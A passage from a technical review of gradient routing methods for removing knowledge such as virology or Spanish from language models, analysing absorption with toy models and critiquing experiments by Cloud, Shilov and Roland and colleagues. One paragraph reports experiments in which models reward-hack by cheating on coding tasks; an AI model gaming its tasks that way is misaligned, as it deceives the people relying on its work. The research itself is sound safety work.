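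$$\tau\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma),$$

where $s$ is the target strength and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. With $s = 1$ and a start of 0.001, the strength takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.5, but only 1.1 more to reach 0.9. A nonlinear network trained on the same task had similar learning curves, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

Now let $f$ and $r$ each be a two-layer pathway with starting strength $s_0$:

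$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2f\,e, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = 2u\,r\,e.$$

In percentage terms, $r$ grows $u$ times as fast as $f$, so

$$r = s_0\left(\frac{f}{s_0}\right)^{u}.$$

To grow from 0.001 to about 1, $f$ must double ten times. The error is then gone, so neither part grows any further. If 20% of the forget data is unlabeled, $r$ doubles only twice in that time and ends at 0.004. If half is unlabeled, $r$ doubles about five times and ends at 0.03.

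A small region is also less of a handicap. When a pathway consists of many neurons, each neuron's contribution doubles at the same rate, however many neurons there are. A region with 1/32 as many neurons therefore starts five doublings behind but doesn't grow more slowly. The table gives the final value of $r$, with $r$ starting at 0.001 in the two-layer rows:

| Model | 20% unlabeled | 50% unlabeled | 90% unlabeled | No labels |
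|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, equal speeds | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Additive, region 1/32 as fast | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Two-layer, equal starts | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Two-layer, region starts 1/32 as strong | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The two models also separate the two effects that Ward and colleagues distinguish. The additive model with equal speeds shows only inoculation. An unlabeled example always divides its update evenly between $f$ and $r$, even as the updates get smaller with the falling error. The two-layer model shows absorption in the strict sense as well as inoculation. The rest's share of each unlabeled update is $r/(f+r)$. With 20% of the data unlabeled, this share falls from 50% at the start to about 2% when $f$ reaches 0.1, and to 0.4% at the end.

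More layers strengthen the effect. In a pathway with $L$ layers of equal weights, growth is proportional to the strength raised to the power $2 - 2/L$. This power is 0 for one layer, which is the additive model, and 1 for two layers. With four layers and equal starts of 0.001, $r$ ends at about 0.0015 for $u = 0.2$ and 0.004 for $u = 0.5$.

Self-reinforcement helps whichever part grows faster, which may not be the region. If the developer gives the region a lower learning rate, so that its percentage growth is $k$ times what it would otherwise be, the exponent in the formula becomes $u/k$. With $k = 0.1$ and $u = 0.2$, the rest grows twice as fast as the region in percentage terms and ends with 97% of the fact. The additive model would put $r$ at 67%.

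### Related and unrelated facts

So far, the labeled and unlabeled examples have taught the same fact. Suppose instead that a labeled journal article teaches one fact and an unlabeled protocol teaches another. Let $c$ be the similarity between the features the network uses for the two facts, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

In the additive model, suppose the network learns the labeled fact first. Only the region may change, so $f$ reaches 1 on that fact. The region now also contributes $c$ to the prediction of the unlabeled fact, because the two share features. An error of $1-c$ remains. The protocol may change both parts, with speeds $k$ and 1, so they divide this error and the rest ends at

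$$r = \frac{1-c}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 1$, $r$ is 0.05 when $c = 0.9$, 0.25 when $c = 0.5$, and 0.5 when $c = 0$. Here $c$ measures similarity between the features the network uses, so it may be near zero if the region has merely memorized the journal article.

At $c = 0$, the region still takes half of the new fact, only because it is active and can change. It would also take half of an unrelated fact, such as one about baking bread. Researchers who delete a region and find that the model has become worse at virology therefore can't attribute the loss to the labels without comparing the result with an unrouted control model.

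Ward and colleagues ran this control in experiments on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. In an arithmetic puzzle that the model answers in code, the unrouted model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after they deleted the region, compared with nearly zero for the routed model. In a larger experiment on coding tasks, when they prompted the models to cheat, the unrouted model did so on about 80% of tasks and the routed model on none. Without that prompt, the unrouted model cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so routing could not have reduced cheating by much.

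The formula for $r$ also applies to retain data. An unlabeled text on gene therapy with a similarity of 0.5 to labeled virology leaves only 0.25 of its fact in the rest of the network, compared with 0.5 for an unrelated fact. Absorption removes this harmless knowledge for the same reason it removes unlabeled forget data. Switching the region off for labeled retain data, as Shilov and colleagues do, reduces the damage but doesn't protect harmless texts without labels.

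Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found this kind of damage in language models trained partly on repeated texts. They let repeated texts change only a set of "memorization" neurons and let all other texts change only the remaining neurons. Deleting the memorization neurons increased the loss on new text, and the increase grew as training went on. They call this *co-adaptation*. For a two-layer linear network, they proved that deleting the memorization neuron does not produce the same network as training without the repeated example, because the neuron's activity changed the other neurons' gradients throughout training.

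### Why the region must take part in the prediction

Switching the region off whenever a text lacks a virology label, to avoid co-adaptation, would let the rest of the network learn the fact from unlabeled forget texts. The prediction on such a text would be $r$ alone, so the error would be $1-r$ whatever the value of $f$. Training would continue until $r = 1$, just as it does with filtering. If labeled examples use both parts, they would then push $f$ back to 0, because the rest can already predict the fact by itself, and ablating the region would remove nothing.

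DEMix has a similar problem, except that it runs only the forget module on labeled texts, so the network ends up with a separate copy of the fact in each module.

A *gate*, which multiplies a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, can cause the same problem less visibly. Gates are useful because they often train the network to work with little input from the region, so ablating the region should disrupt the network less. But a gate near zero on unlabeled forget data nearly removes the region from the forward pass, so the rest of the network learns that data instead.

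In the example with two facts, a gate value of $g$ reduces the region's initial contribution on the unlabeled fact from $c$ to $gc$. At $c = 0.9$, the error is 0.1 with a fully open gate and 0.55 with a half-open one. The gate therefore has to detect virology texts that nobody labeled and open on them, which brings back much of the original labeling problem. Leaving the region on for every unlabeled text avoids this problem but causes some co-adaptation.

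### Gradient starvation

Machine learning researchers had already described how one part of a network can stop another from learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Its simplified dataset has one feature in every example and another in only a fraction $\lambda$. This closely resembles gradient routing, where every forget example trains the specialized region but only a fraction $u$ also trains the ordinary parameters. Unlike the rarer feature, which is missing from the other examples, the ordinary parameters contribute to every prediction, but labeled texts can't change them.

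Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea precise for networks trained with cross-entropy, the type of loss that language models use. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that a stronger feature $i$ leaves the network less responsive to feature $j$. Once the network handles an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little gradient for learning any other.

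They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane and a network of 500 hidden neurons. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. A slight shift of the points made the classes separable by a narrow margin along the horizontal axis. The network then relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one.

Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that starvation occurs between two coupled features of unequal strength. Their proof covers two-class problems and very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters. It deals with features that differ in strength in the data, not groups of parameters with different restrictions on updates. It therefore supports the idea that existing features suppress the learning of others, but it doesn't prove that routing confines a concept to a region. They usually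 treat starvation as a defect, because the ignored feature may be the one that matters on new data, whereas gradient routing is meant to cause it.

Cross-entropy also changes what a given value of $r$ means, because a modest surviving share of the log-odds can preserve most of the useful knowledge. For a choice between two answers, let $f + r$ be the log-odds of the correct one. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 99.8%. If a third of that survives ablation, as in the additive model with half the data unlabeled, the remaining log-odds of 2 still give a probability of 88%. In the two-layer model, the remaining log-odds are only about 0.08, which gives a probability of 52%, close to chance.

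### Blocking in animal learning

Psychologists call a very similar effect *blocking*, which Leon Kamin discovered in conditioning experiments. An animal first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a tone, again followed by food. When the tone later sounds alone, the animal hardly responds, although animals that never had the first phase do learn about the tone.

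Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's explanation uses the same arithmetic as the additive model. On each trial, the association of every cue present changes in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and the *sum* of those cues' predictions. If the light already fully predicts the food, that difference is zero and the tone gains no association.

The designated region corresponds to the light, and the rest of the network corresponds to the tone. Labeled examples train the region first, and an unlabeled example about the same fact then presents both cues together. This is the case $c = 1$, in which $r$ stays at 0. Switching the region off on unlabeled texts is like leaving out the light in the second phase, so the tone becomes a good predictor of food.

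Some psychologists explain blocking differently. Under Ralph Miller's comparator hypothesis, the animal does learn about the tone, and competition with the light suppresses the response only during the test. Similarly, a network could still contain a fact that does not appear in its outputs after ablation, and a relearning test might reveal it.

### What these models leave out

The optimizer may be the most important omission. The equations assume plain gradient descent with tiny steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. If an ordinary weight receives a gradient on only a fraction $u$ of training steps, its average gradient is multiplied by $u$ and Adam's estimate of the gradient's size by $\sqrt{u}$. The weight therefore learns $\sqrt{u}$ times as fast as one in the region, rather than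 $u$ times as fast, as it would under plain gradient descent.

Adam also removes most of the advantage of being strong, because a weight with a small gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. In the two-layer model with equal starts, both weights of the ordinary pathway grow at $\sqrt{u}$ times the region's speed, so $r$ approaches $u/(1+u)$. For $u = 0.2$, this limit is 0.17, as in the additive model, instead of 0.004. Ward and colleagues compute Adam's estimate of the gradient's size from the *unrouted* gradient, so that Adam doesn't cancel their changes to the gradient's scale. In the two-layer model, this would bring $r$ down to about 0.04. These figures ignore retain data, which also affect Adam's estimates.

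The experimental evidence on Adam is mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on artificial clusters of points and finds that Adam learns richer and more diverse features, while gradient descent learns a straight boundary. That suggests starvation is weaker with Adam. But when Pezeshki and colleagues tried Adam on their points in a plane, their network still did not use the vertical coordinate.

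A high learning rate can undo the concentration of knowledge in one pathway. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied parallel pathways whose outputs add up, as $f$ and $r$ do. At low learning rates, a pathway with a slight initial advantage ends up carrying nearly the whole signal. In deep networks, however, the loss is sharply curved at that solution, and gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. Dividing the signal equally among $H$ pathways of $L$ layers multiplies the curvature by $H^{2/L-1}$, or about 0.54 for two pathways of 20 layers. At high enough learning rates, the network oscillates and signal shifts from the dominant pathway to the weaker ones. Kim and Lee saw the same shift in a small nonlinear network. If this happens under gradient routing, training on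 unlabeled examples could gradually move knowledge out of the region.

Real networks also have many features, and forget and retain data share a lot of them. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes learning in linear networks with switchable pathways as a race in which, other things being equal, weights that serve more tasks learn faster. This could favor the ordinary parameters, because retain data also train them on general biology. Suppose retain data have already raised a shared feature's strength to 0.1 in the ordinary parameters, while the region starts at 0.001. With 20% of the forget data unlabeled, the two-layer model then gives $r$ = 0.36, about 90 times its value with equal starts.

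Shared layers also make the division less distinct. The models treat $f$ and $r$ as separate paths from input to output, but in a transformer the designated neurons read the output of earlier layers and pass their own output to later ones. Separating the parts more strictly can hurt performance. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, the model with masked gradients had a higher loss on new text than an ordinary one, even before they deleted anything. They attribute this to the lack of neurons that every text can train.

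Finally, the order of the data affects how much the rest learns about the unlabeled fact. In the additive model with two facts, $k = 1$ and $c = 0.9$, the rest ends with 0.05 of the unlabeled fact if the labeled fact comes first, but 0.5 if it comes second. Both amounts change if training returns to both facts. What the rest has learned about the unlabeled fact also raises the prediction for the labeled fact above 1. Correcting this shrinks the region's contribution, so some error reappears on the unlabeled fact, and the rest learns part of that error. After many rounds, $r$ reaches $1/((1+k)(1+c))$, or 0.26, whichever fact came first.

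Early differences last longer in deeper networks. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) temporarily stopped one of two parallel pathways from learning. In a simulation with four layers, when they paused one pathway for the first 150 passes through the data, every feature ended up in the other pathway. A pause of the same length after pass 750 had almost no effect, because both pathways had already learned the features.

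In another of their simulations, one pathway was paused for the first 200 passes, and the other permanently lacked one feature. The paused pathway later learned only the missing feature. This suggests that labeled examples in gradient routing should come early in training and cover every part of the concept, since the rest of the network will learn whatever the region can't supply.

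## Experiments with labels missing at random

Researchers can measure how much unlabeled forget data changes the ordinary parameters of a real network by taking a dataset with known labels, hiding some of them at random, and training with the rest. Cloud and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues have each done this with language models. Each group found that deleting the designated region left a model worse at the target concept than one trained on data filtered with the same incomplete labels. Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent replications.

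Hiding labels at random is also a milder test of absorption than leaving whole kinds of forget text unlabeled.

### Expand-Route-Ablate

Cloud and colleagues trained a transformer with 28 million parameters on 400,000 short children's stories written by a language model. Their target concept was trees. A story counted as forget data if it contained "tree", "forest" or "woodland", in the singular or plural, and 20% of the stories did. When they hid half the labels, they trained on 40,000 of these 80,000 stories as forget data and on the other 40,000 as retain data.

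Their method, Expand-Route-Ablate, has three steps:

1. *Expand* adds 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of the network's eight layers.
2. *Route* trains the whole network from scratch, but changes the gradients that reach the original neurons in those five layers when the network reads a labeled forget story.
3. *Ablate* deletes the added neurons and repairs some of the damage by training on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

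The routing rule sets a weight for each token's gradient at the original neurons. Words that are equally common in all stories, such as "the", keep the normal weight of 1. A word that occurs only in forget stories, such as "tree", gets a weight of −0.75. This is harsher than a simple mask because the negative sign reverses the gradient, so the original neurons become worse at predicting "tree" while the added neurons become better at it.

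Other words fall in between. "Bird" makes up 73 of every 10,000 tokens in forget stories and 19 of every 10,000 in the rest, and Cloud and colleagues gave it a mixing weight of 0.585. The original neurons then receive

$$0.585 \times 1 + 0.415 \times (-0.75) \approx 0.27$$

of the normal gradient. They still learn about birds from labeled forget stories, but at about a quarter of the usual strength.

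Cloud and colleagues compared this method with three others that used the same labels. Data filtering trained a new model without the labeled forget stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) fine-tuned an ordinary trained model until labeled forget stories produced random activations. DEMix trained one set of MLPs on labeled forget stories and another on everything else, and the researchers then deleted the first set. They trained at least five models per setting.

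Whenever labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the forget loss more than any of the other methods. With complete labels, RMU produced the highest forget loss.

The relearning test gave similar results. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest forget loss it reached. They then subtracted the forget loss the model had before unlearning, because routing makes the network worse at predicting stories even before ablation, and that damage should not count as forgetting. Expand-Route-Ablate still had the largest effect at every level of labeling below 100%. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust, and relearning undid most of RMU's effect. Expand-Route-Ablate did about as well as RMU in this case, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

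The relearning result makes it less likely that the original neurons learned about trees from the unlabeled stories but depended on the added neurons to use that knowledge. If they had, a little fine-tuning should have restored it. But 64 stories are few compared with 80,000, so more extensive fine-tuning might have recovered more.

#### The cost to other stories

The retain loss rose in proportion to the amount of data that Cloud and colleagues routed. In a discussion of the work, they acknowledged that their way of applying the method "hurts performance a lot".

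Text from ablated models trained on a larger set of 1.6 million stories shows the damage. Given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, one model wrote that the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy". The missing noun was probably "tree". Removing a concept this way can spoil sentences in stories that are mostly about something else.

Cloud and colleagues also warn that the method is sensitive to the choice of routed data, region and mask weights, which makes it hard to balance forgetting against retain loss.

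#### Did routing cause the forgetting?

To check whether deleting neurons was enough to cause the forgetting, Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting those neurons barely changed its loss. Routing was therefore responsible for the forgetting, but this result doesn't establish that absorption caused it.

Reversed gradients are another possible explanation. Labeled stories push the original neurons away from predicting "tree" and unlabeled stories push them toward it, so the two effects could partly cancel out even if the added neurons absorbed nothing. Cloud and colleagues worried about a related "internal tug of war", in which the original neurons lower the probability of routed words and the added neurons raise it. The high forget loss after ablation might then come mainly from a few suppressed words.

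Cloud and colleagues looked into this by comparing the ablated model with one trained only on retain stories. On forget stories, the ablated model had a higher average loss than the retain-only model on words they had *not* routed, and a lower one on routed words. If ablation had suppressed only the routed words, the pattern would have been the opposite. But the comparison is weak evidence for absorption. A model that has never seen the word "tree" will assign it almost no probability, so the ablated model could easily have a lower loss on that word. Its higher loss on the other words could come from general damage to the network. Cloud and colleagues call these measurements preliminary.

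A commenter on Cloud and colleagues' post asked for a comparison with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on labeled forget data while fine-tuning on retain data, and suggested existing methods for cases where only part of the forget data is known. Cloud and colleagues replied that RMU represented methods applied after training, but the commenter thought RMU was probably easier to reverse than gradient ascent. A comparison with gradient ascent would have been especially useful because Expand-Route-Ablate itself reverses some gradients.

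### DEMix as a contrast

DEMix did so badly with missing labels that deleting its forget MLPs *lowered* the forget loss. With half the forget stories labeled, the forget MLPs train on 40,000 stories, and the retain MLPs train on the other 360,000, including the 40,000 unlabeled stories about trees. The retain MLPs end up better at predicting forget stories than the forget MLPs are.

Cloud and colleagues take this as support for their account of absorption, since DEMix's forget MLPs are inactive on unlabeled text. But another weakness of DEMix is that its MLPs share nothing, so each set has to learn ordinary English separately.

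Roland and colleagues found the same weakness with complete labels, on a different collection of children's stories with 48 topics. They set aside four topics and measured how well DEMix predicted the general stories and the set-aside topics that it was supposed to keep. Its compute ratios were 0.25 and 0.18, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for their own method. So DEMix would probably do badly in Cloud and colleagues' experiment even if absorption didn't exist.

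A cleaner test would change Expand-Route-Ablate only by switching off the added neurons on unlabeled stories. If the standard account of absorption is right, this should remove most of the method's advantage over filtering. None of the three papers reports this test.

### Selective Gradient Masking and the removal of Spanish

Shilov and colleagues replaced the reversed gradients with a parameter mask. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), uses labeled forget data to update only the designated region, labeled retain data to train the rest of the network with that region switched off, and unlabeled data to train the whole network.

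The researchers tested whether SGTM could remove Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters. The training text was 466 million tokens of children's stories in English and 718 million tokens of the same stories translated into Spanish by Claude 3 Haiku. The Spanish version is longer because the tokenizer, designed mainly for English, splits Spanish words into more pieces. The Spanish forget data therefore made up about 61% of the corpus, far more than a developer would expect for a dangerous subject.

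With complete labels, all the Spanish text is labeled as forget data. A random quarter of the English text is labeled as retain data, and the rest is unlabeled. To simulate missing labels, Shilov and colleagues moved a growing share of the Spanish text into the unlabeled group.

The *embeddings*, the vectors that represent individual tokens, were exempt from these rules. They were trained on all the text and stayed in place after ablation. Shilov and colleagues chose this because many tokens in the Spanish text never occur in the English text. As a result, the ablated model could still have some information about which Spanish words are similar, even if it can't use that information well.

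At every nonzero rate of missing labels, SGTM produced a higher calibrated forget loss than filtering. Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories were unlabeled, but SGTM's forget loss hardly changed with up to 20% of the Spanish data unlabeled. Shilov and colleagues also tested the older style of gradient routing. Its forget loss also fell more slowly than filtering's as more labels were removed, but SGTM had better forget loss and retain loss at every rate they tried. SGTM uses a plain mask, so its advantage can't come from reversed gradients.

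SGTM had a higher retain loss than filtering, so it may simply have been a worse model. Shilov and colleagues examined this possibility with 1% of the Spanish unlabeled. SGTM's final retain loss was about the same as the filtered model's 80% of the way through training. At any given retain loss, however, SGTM had a higher forget loss than filtering, so a general loss of ability can't explain the whole difference. SGTM's final forget loss was nearly the same as that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data. SGTM also needed less extra compute than some people had feared. One commenter on Cloud and colleagues' earlier post had been unsure whether such techniques could ever need less than ten times the usual compute.

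Spanish is an easy target in one respect, since the two languages share relatively few words, while a virology paper and a cell biology paper have much more in common. But *entanglement* is partly a result of training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that SGTM made biology less entangled with other subjects in models trained on Wikipedia. That experiment used labels for all the biology articles, so it doesn't show whether the same happens when many labels are missing.

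### How much leaked

To express the result as leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English text plus different amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve relating the amount of Spanish text to forget loss. They then interpolated between the two nearest ordinary models to find the amount of Spanish text that gives the same forget loss as the ablated SGTM model.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM trained on about 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was

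$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7%. Since 965,000 tokens are only 0.13% of all the Spanish text, a filter would have to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish to do equally well. SGTM did it with labels on 80%.

The 64-million-parameter model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish tokens unlabeled. At 40%, about 287 million tokens are unlabeled, so 2% leakage would be equivalent to ordinary training on about 5.7 million Spanish tokens.

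These numbers are probably too low, because Shilov and colleagues calculated them without output calibration to avoid extra choices when comparing models of different sizes. Without calibration, the ablated model's forget loss may be inflated because the model assigns too little probability to Spanish tokens overall. The ordinary models on the curve don't have this problem because they haven't lost any parameters. The comparison therefore makes the SGTM model appear to have learned from less Spanish than it did.

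The error could be large, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in text. Suppose every tenfold increase in Spanish text lowers an ordinary model's loss by 1. If poor calibration added 0.3 to the ablated model's loss, the true leakage would be about 1.3% instead of 0.7%. If it added 1, the true leakage would be nearly 7%, still far below the 100% leakage of filtering. SGTM also beat filtering on calibrated losses. The finding that SGTM removes more Spanish than filtering is therefore much more secure than the 0.7% figure.

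#### Larger models

Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement with models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Leakage was consistently lower in larger models. They kept the region at one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer, so its share of the MLP neurons shrank from 12.5% in the smallest model to 3.1% in the largest. If a region's ability to attract learning depended mainly on its relative size, as in the additive model with unequal speeds, leakage should have increased with model size.

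The decline is encouraging, but the larger models also trained for longer. The largest took about eight times as many training steps as the smallest, so it saw about eight times as many unlabeled Spanish tokens at any given rate of missing labels. Because leakage is calculated by dividing by the number of unlabeled tokens, it would have fallen by a factor of about eight even if the leaked knowledge had been equivalent to the same number of tokens at every size.

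It's not obvious whether the percentage or the absolute number of leaked tokens matters more for safety. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which a roughly constant number of malicious examples was enough to influence models of any size. They argue that filters must therefore become more accurate as models grow, while SGTM seems to become more effective. But if the absolute number matters more, a developer would also want to know whether the equivalent number of leaked tokens, and not just the percentage, falls with scale.

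### When the labels also include retain data

A real classifier also labels some harmless text as forget data. Shilov and colleagues simulated both kinds of error in the bilingual experiment by varying the share of Spanish that the classifier caught and the share of English that it wrongly flagged. They kept a correctly labeled tenth of the English as retain data throughout.

Suppose the classifier catches 60% of the Spanish and wrongly flags 20% of the English. The labeled forget group then contains 431 million Spanish tokens and 93 million English tokens. Filtering discards all these tokens. SGTM trains on them but lets them change only the region, which it later deletes. With either method, the final model gains little from the wrongly flagged English.

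In most of these combinations, SGTM had a higher retain loss than filtering. The gap was largest when the classifier was accurate and narrowed as accuracy fell, probably because filtering was losing more English text. SGTM had a clear advantage on forget loss at most settings, unless the classifier caught all the Spanish. The advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it.

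These errors were random, so a wrongly flagged story was no more like Spanish than any other English story. A real virology classifier would mostly make mistakes on texts about closely related subjects, such as immunology. Training the region on those texts could cause other immunology knowledge to be stored there too, and ablation would then remove more useful knowledge than this experiment suggests.

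Developers who use a classifier can also choose its threshold for flagging text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that artificial label noise made filtering substantially worse, but that a weak classifier could become a good filter if the developer lowered its threshold until it caught nearly all the forget data. A lower threshold also flags more harmless text, though larger models can partly make up for this. Experiments that hide labels at random don't allow this adjustment, because hidden labels have no classifier scores. They therefore show how filtering performs with a fixed set of incomplete labels, but not how well it could perform if a developer tuned a given classifier's threshold.

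### GRAM

Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to put several target concepts in separate parts of one network. The aim is to let a developer provide different users with versions that have different knowledge. They expand each layer's MLP with one small module per concept. If $E_1$ is the main MLP, or *core*, and $E_2,\dots,E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

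$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is active and 0 if it isn't. The core is always active. To remove a concept after training, the developer sets its module's $m_i$ to 0.

Each type of training text has its own rule. Here "core parameters" means everything outside the modules, including the attention heads and embeddings:

| Training batch | Active parts | Parameters that change |
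|---|---|---|
| Labeled general text | Core, and sometimes one random module | All active parts |
| Labeled text on concept $i$ | Core and module $i$ | Module $i$ always, core parameters with probability $p_{as}$ |
| Unlabeled text | Core and all modules | All |

Switching on a random module for some of the general text teaches the network to predict general text well with or without the modules. The probability of switching one on has to be moderate. In experiments on children's stories, always switching one on made the core depend on the modules, and deleting the modules lowered the core's compute ratio on general stories to 0.79.

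The probability $p_{as}$ is a more important difference from SGTM. At 0, labeled forget text never changes the core parameters. At 1, it always does, as in ordinary training. Roland and colleagues varied it on the children's stories with complete labels:

| $p_{as}$ | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
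| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

All the numbers are compute ratios. Blocking every update gives the best removal but hurts everything else, so Roland and colleagues recommend a value between 0.3 and 0.5.

The second row is also a partial control. Even with no gradients blocked, deleting a module lowered the compute ratio on its topic from the baseline's 1 to 0.89, about a third of the total reduction to 0.69. Giving a topic its own module therefore has some effect without masking, but most of the forgetting, and nearly all of the resistance to relearning, depended on blocking updates to the core.

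#### Complete labels and larger models

Roland and colleagues' main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and 16 billion tokens of web text, general code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens for each of four concepts: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as data filtering, and it produced five versions of the model in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering, whereas fine-tuning mostly restored the abilities suppressed by MaxEnt, a method applied after training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the compute ratio on removed concepts fell with size for both GRAM and filtering. The researchers note in a summary that larger models were still better at those concepts in absolute terms. The results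 at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single training runs. Roland and colleagues studied missing labels at only one size, so it is unknown whether absorption follows the same trend.

#### Half the labels removed

For the experiment with missing labels, Roland and colleagues used a smaller model, with 400 million parameters. They hid the labels on half of the training text, including both general text and text on the four concepts (the forget text). After training, they deleted all four modules and measured how well the remaining network predicted general text and forget text.

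They compared GRAM with filtering and with LoRA, which freezes a network's original parameters and adds small trainable matrices. In the LoRA version, the main network first trained on general text, and the added matrices then trained on the labeled forget text. Both alternatives had to treat unlabeled text as general text, so their main networks learned directly from the unlabeled half of the forget data.

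GRAM had a forget compute ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. The 90% confidence intervals over three runs were about ±0.01. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, compared with 0.99.

The difference is more striking because GRAM let some of the labeled text train the core. Roland and colleagues set $p_{as}$ to 0.5, so labeled forget batches changed the core parameters half of the time, and unlabeled ones always did. If we ignore some extra repetition of the labeled text, the core trained on about three quarters of the forget batches, while the filtered network trained on only half. Yet GRAM's core learned less about the four concepts than the filtered network did, which is difficult to explain unless the modules took over some of the learning or the core came to depend on them.

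A model learns things from general text that help it predict virology papers, such as grammar and basic biology, so even perfect filtering leaves a forget compute ratio well above zero. In a separate experiment at 200 million parameters with complete labels, the ratio was 0.61 for LoRA and 0.69 for GRAM. Much of the 0.60 in the experiment with missing labels therefore probably came from general text, and the figure doesn't mean that 60% of the knowledge leaked.

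Roland and colleagues also trained a reference model on data filtered with perfect labels. It scored 0.92 on general text, lower than any of the methods with half the labels missing. They suggest that the other models learned things from the forget text that helped on general text. That seems like a large benefit from 1% of the corpus, and the filtered models in the 800-million-parameter experiment averaged 0.99. The reference model may differ from the others in more than its labels, so its score on general text deserves some caution.

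Another reason for caution is that GRAM needed a different design to work well in this experiment. Each module was 10% as wide as the baseline's MLP when labels were complete, but Roland and colleagues shrank each module to 1.25% and the core to 95% when half the labels were hidden. They don't say how the original design performed or whether they made a similar effort to improve LoRA. A developer with incomplete labels might not know which design to choose, because finding out requires correctly labeled test data.

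### Missing controls

The three experiments differ in which alternative explanations they can rule out:

| | Cloud and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues (Spanish) | Roland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget data in the corpus | 20% of stories | 61% of tokens | 1% of tokens |
| Effect of labeled forget data on ordinary parameters | Weakened or reversed | None, except in embeddings | Blocked half of the time |
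| Output calibration | None, but brief fine-tuning on retain stories | Yes, except for leakage | None reported |
| Region deleted from an unrouted model | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Relearning test with labels missing | Yes | No | No |

An unrouted control would be especially useful for SGTM, because its *retain* labels also carry information. The region is switched off when the model trains on English with a retain label, but it is always on for Spanish. Even if nobody labeled any Spanish, the ordinary parameters would learn to handle English without the region but would never have to handle Spanish without it. The region might then specialize in Spanish to some extent, and deleting it would harm Spanish more than English. This could account for some of the forgetting that Shilov and colleagues attribute to forget labels. Training a model with the retain labels but no forget labels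 would show how much.

In GRAM, deleting the modules might harm rare subjects more than general text even without routing. Each of the four concepts made up only about 0.25% of the corpus, and a network may store rare knowledge less securely than common knowledge. The compute ratio of 0.96 on general text shows that deletion did little damage there, but it doesn't show how much deletion would harm virology without routing. Cloud and colleagues' control is reassuring because deleting unrouted neurons hardly affected stories about trees, but trees were a common subject, mentioned in a fifth of their stories.

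The lack of relearning tests is a more serious gap. The region and the ordinary parameters are most likely to become dependent on each other when unlabeled text trains them together. The ordinary parameters could then contain a lot of knowledge of Spanish or virology that stops working once the region is removed. Output calibration can correct the overall frequency of words but can't make that knowledge usable again, so a calibrated forget loss could still be misleading. Shilov and colleagues ran a relearning test on a model trained on Wikipedia, but not on the bilingual model. Roland and colleagues ran theirs only on models trained with complete labels. Only Cloud and colleagues tested relearning with labels missing, using the method with reversed gradients.

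All three groups favor absorption as the explanation, but in their experiments with missing labels they measured only how well the network predicts text after ablation. Shilov and colleagues recorded which parameters received larger gradients from Spanish text, but they did so in a model trained with complete labels. Roland and colleagues treat absorption as a hypothesis that still needs direct testing.

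## Experiments with labels that cover only part of a concept

Labels that cover only part of a concept are a harder test of absorption than labels missing at random, because the unlabeled examples differ in kind from the labeled ones. If a keyword list finds virology journal articles but misses laboratory protocols, the region can help predict protocols only through features it learned from the articles.

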